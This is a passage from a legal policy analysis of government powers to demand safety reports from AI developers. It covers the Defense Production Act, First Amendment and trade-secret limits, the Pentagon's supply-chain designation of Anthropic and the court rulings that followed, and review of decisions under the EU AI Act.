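Lawyers who defend the order can also point out that this power is mild compared with others in the Act. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes the information power, in Title VII, from Title I, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. A judge could therefore uphold the reporting requirement without accepting that a president may direct what AI companies build.

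The institute also thinks that Biden's use of the Act made it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. This began to matter in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions. The institute called the likely move from Title VII to Title I "an enormous escalation".

Much of Mehra's objection is to the reasons given for Biden's order, and a later president could give different ones. She expects that courts would defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order could require much of what Biden's did.

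No court settled the question because nobody with a reason to sue did so while the reporting duty was in force. The few companies covered had little paperwork to file, and a lawsuit would have antagonized the department that issues their export licenses. Trade groups could comment on the proposed rule, but they could hardly challenge it before it became final. Trump then revoked the order.

The Act is temporary. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* gave its expiry date as September 30, 2026. On October 8, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries, which suggests that Congress had extended the Act or that officials believed their funding power had survived. The power in the information section lasts for two years after the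 Act lapses, so the government might still have been able to demand reports for a time even if the Act had expired.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would restructure the Defense Production Act, partly by having several officials share decisions about its Title III funding. A tighter definition of national defense would do more to settle the argument about AI. In a Cato Institute essay, *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that administrations of both parties have kept expanding that definition to subsidize industries they favor.

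### Compelled speech and trade secrets

A reporting law requires companies to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to do that. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, and stricter when the business has to give an opinion.

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked reporting requirements in two California laws. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their products might expose children to harmful content. The court treated the reports in *NetChoice* as compelled speech even though they were for state officials, not the public. Keeping AI reports confidential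 would therefore not remove the constitutional problem.

The 2023 order mostly asked for facts, such as test results and who held a model's weights. A court would probably have accepted these as ordinary business disclosures. A duty to explain why a model's risks are acceptable is easier to challenge, because it asks for the company's opinion on a disputed question. This is awkward for supporters of reporting, because Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor to justify its conduct, and the justification is the part of a report that a developer could most plausibly refuse to write.

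The government would have a good answer. Drug companies routinely have to tell officials about the dangers of their products, and a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen is more like a drug's dangers than like a debate about hate speech. But a rule that required tests for political bias would invite the same challenge that succeeded in the social media case.

In December 2025, the developer xAI sued California over a state law that makes developers publish information about their training data. It claimed that the law compelled speech and took its property, namely its trade secrets.

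Federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime. The Constitution can also require the government to pay the company for trade secrets it reveals. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's disclosure of health and safety data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed them after promising confidentiality. A company that submitted data knowing the law allowed disclosure had no such claim.

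Legislators who want reports to be public should decide this before companies file them. New York and California can make developers publish their safety frameworks because the companies know from the start that the public will read them. The federal government would take a much greater risk by publishing answers it collected in confidence in 2024.

### Where judges have least to say

A developer that thought a federal reporting rule was unreasonable could have challenged it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside "arbitrary" decisions by agencies. But Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from that kind of review.

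A company can appeal an export control order to the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal. In court, the company has to show that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their legal powers. In June 2026, Anthropic had evidence that eight other models could do what had alarmed officials about Fable. That would have been a strong reason to call the order arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but companies can't use that Act to challenge export controls, so the evidence would have helped mainly to support another claim, such as retaliation.

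Judges also defer more to presidents on national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which Mehra discusses, the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry from several countries after a very deferential review.

A developer that agrees to an informal request, as under the June 2026 order, has even less to challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten a group's business partners to suppress its speech. A company could use that ruling if officials punished it for criticizing them, but the ruling would help much less if they only wanted it to delay a launch.

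### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began as a contract disagreement, tested how far courts will protect a developer that officials want to punish. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts in detail.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together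 they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Dario Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business. The Pentagon completed the formal designation on March 3.

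Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during an active conflict.

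Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By August the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot access or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

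The memo also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Two days after writing it, the official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

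On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because the Pentagon had since heard and rejected Anthropic's objections.

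### How two courts reached opposite results

The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the majority read to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, even without bad motives. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

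On retaliation, though, the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its public support for AI regulation. That view has some merit, since Anthropic had supported regulation for years without the Pentagon punishing it. Lin thought the government would not have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its work.

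Lin's explanation fits the broader measures much better. If the Pentagon only wanted a supplier that would accept its terms, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. It did not need to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated commercial work. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and Anthropic's refusal to accept the term is a more believable reason for that exclusion.

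Supporters of the Pentagon say Lin underestimated the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agrees with her that national security must not end judicial review, but argues that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to apply a label that Congress designed for spies and saboteurs, at least under the older law.

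Only one of the two designations is in effect for now, because the other is blocked. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The government's appeal of her March injunction is on hold until the Washington case ends, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

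On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

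The outcome matters for reporting because every developer shapes its models through training, and a safety report may describe how it does so and what the model will refuse to do. Under the majority's reading, officials could cite that description as evidence of a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

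Courts have only partly restrained the retaliation. Judge Lin stopped the broadest measures after 27 days, which is quick for a court. By August, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company had told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller developer might have accepted the contract term rather than wait for the courts to rule.

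### The European checks

The EU's reporting duties come from a law that the European Parliament and the member states passed, so the Commission can't create a duty overnight, as Biden did, or abolish one, as Trump did.

A developer can ask the Commission to reassess its model's designation, but the Commission decides whether to do so. If it does and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

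Article 78 of the AI Act restricts what officials can do with reports. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must also secure the data they collect and delete it when they no longer need it for those purposes. Biden's order contained no comparable duty to delete. Deletion addresses part of the concern that stored reports would be a target for spies, because it leaves less to steal. But the Commission decides when it no longer needs a report, and it may want to keep old reports to compare with new ones.

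Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that other EU product rules give to manufacturers. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it and by when. They must normally give the company at least ten working days to reply before they act. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In Anthropic's account of June 12, the American government gave it 90 minutes and no details. European officials could move that fast in an emergency, but they would have to give their reasons.

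A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. One ground for annulment is "misuse of powers", which covers officials who use a lawful power for a purpose other than its intended one. If the Commission recalled an American model to gain an advantage in trade talks, the developer could challenge the recall on this ground even if the Commission had followed every formal step. The developer would need convincing evidence of the real motive, which officials rarely write down.

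Judges are also cautious about second-guessing the Commission on complex technical questions. They check whether it got the facts right, considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision, but they are unlikely to run their own evaluation of a model.

The bigger weakness of court review is that it is slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in May 2009. The General Court annulled the fine in January 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in October 2024. Intel could wait for its money, but a developer whose model is off the market for even one year has probably lost everything it could have earned from the model. Bringing a case does not suspend the Commission's decision, so the developer would have to ask the court for an interim order and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely accept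 lost revenue as irreparable.

Some of the Commission's power remains open-ended despite these checks. The Act requires developers to use "state of the art" evaluations and allows a recall when it is "necessary and appropriate", but no court has yet interpreted either phrase. It is also unclear whether a company could challenge an information request before the Commission fines it for a poor answer. The technical dialogues that the AI Office prefers usually end without a formal decision, so a developer that changes its model afterward has no decision to challenge in court.

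Courts in both the EU and the US are much better at stopping officials from doing too much than at making them do more. A developer can sue over a recall, but a member of the public who thinks the Commission has ignored an alarming Model Report usually can't sue, because EU courts require a decision to affect the person directly and individually. American courts rarely order an agency to investigate a company. If officials file the reports and do nothing, the pressure to act has to come from legislators and the press.

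### The three regimes compared

| | 2023 US order | June 2026 US order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act, for developers' reports | Presidential order; companies take part voluntarily | Law passed by Parliament and the member states |
| Who sets the threshold | The president at first, then the Secretary of Commerce | Director of the National Security Agency | Legislators; the Commission can amend it or designate a model |
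| Is it public? | Yes, 10^26 operations | No, classified tests | Yes, 10^25 FLOP, with published criteria for designation |
| Power over release | None | None in the order; export controls remain available | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Route of appeal | Federal courts, never used | None specified | Reassessment of a designation; EU courts |
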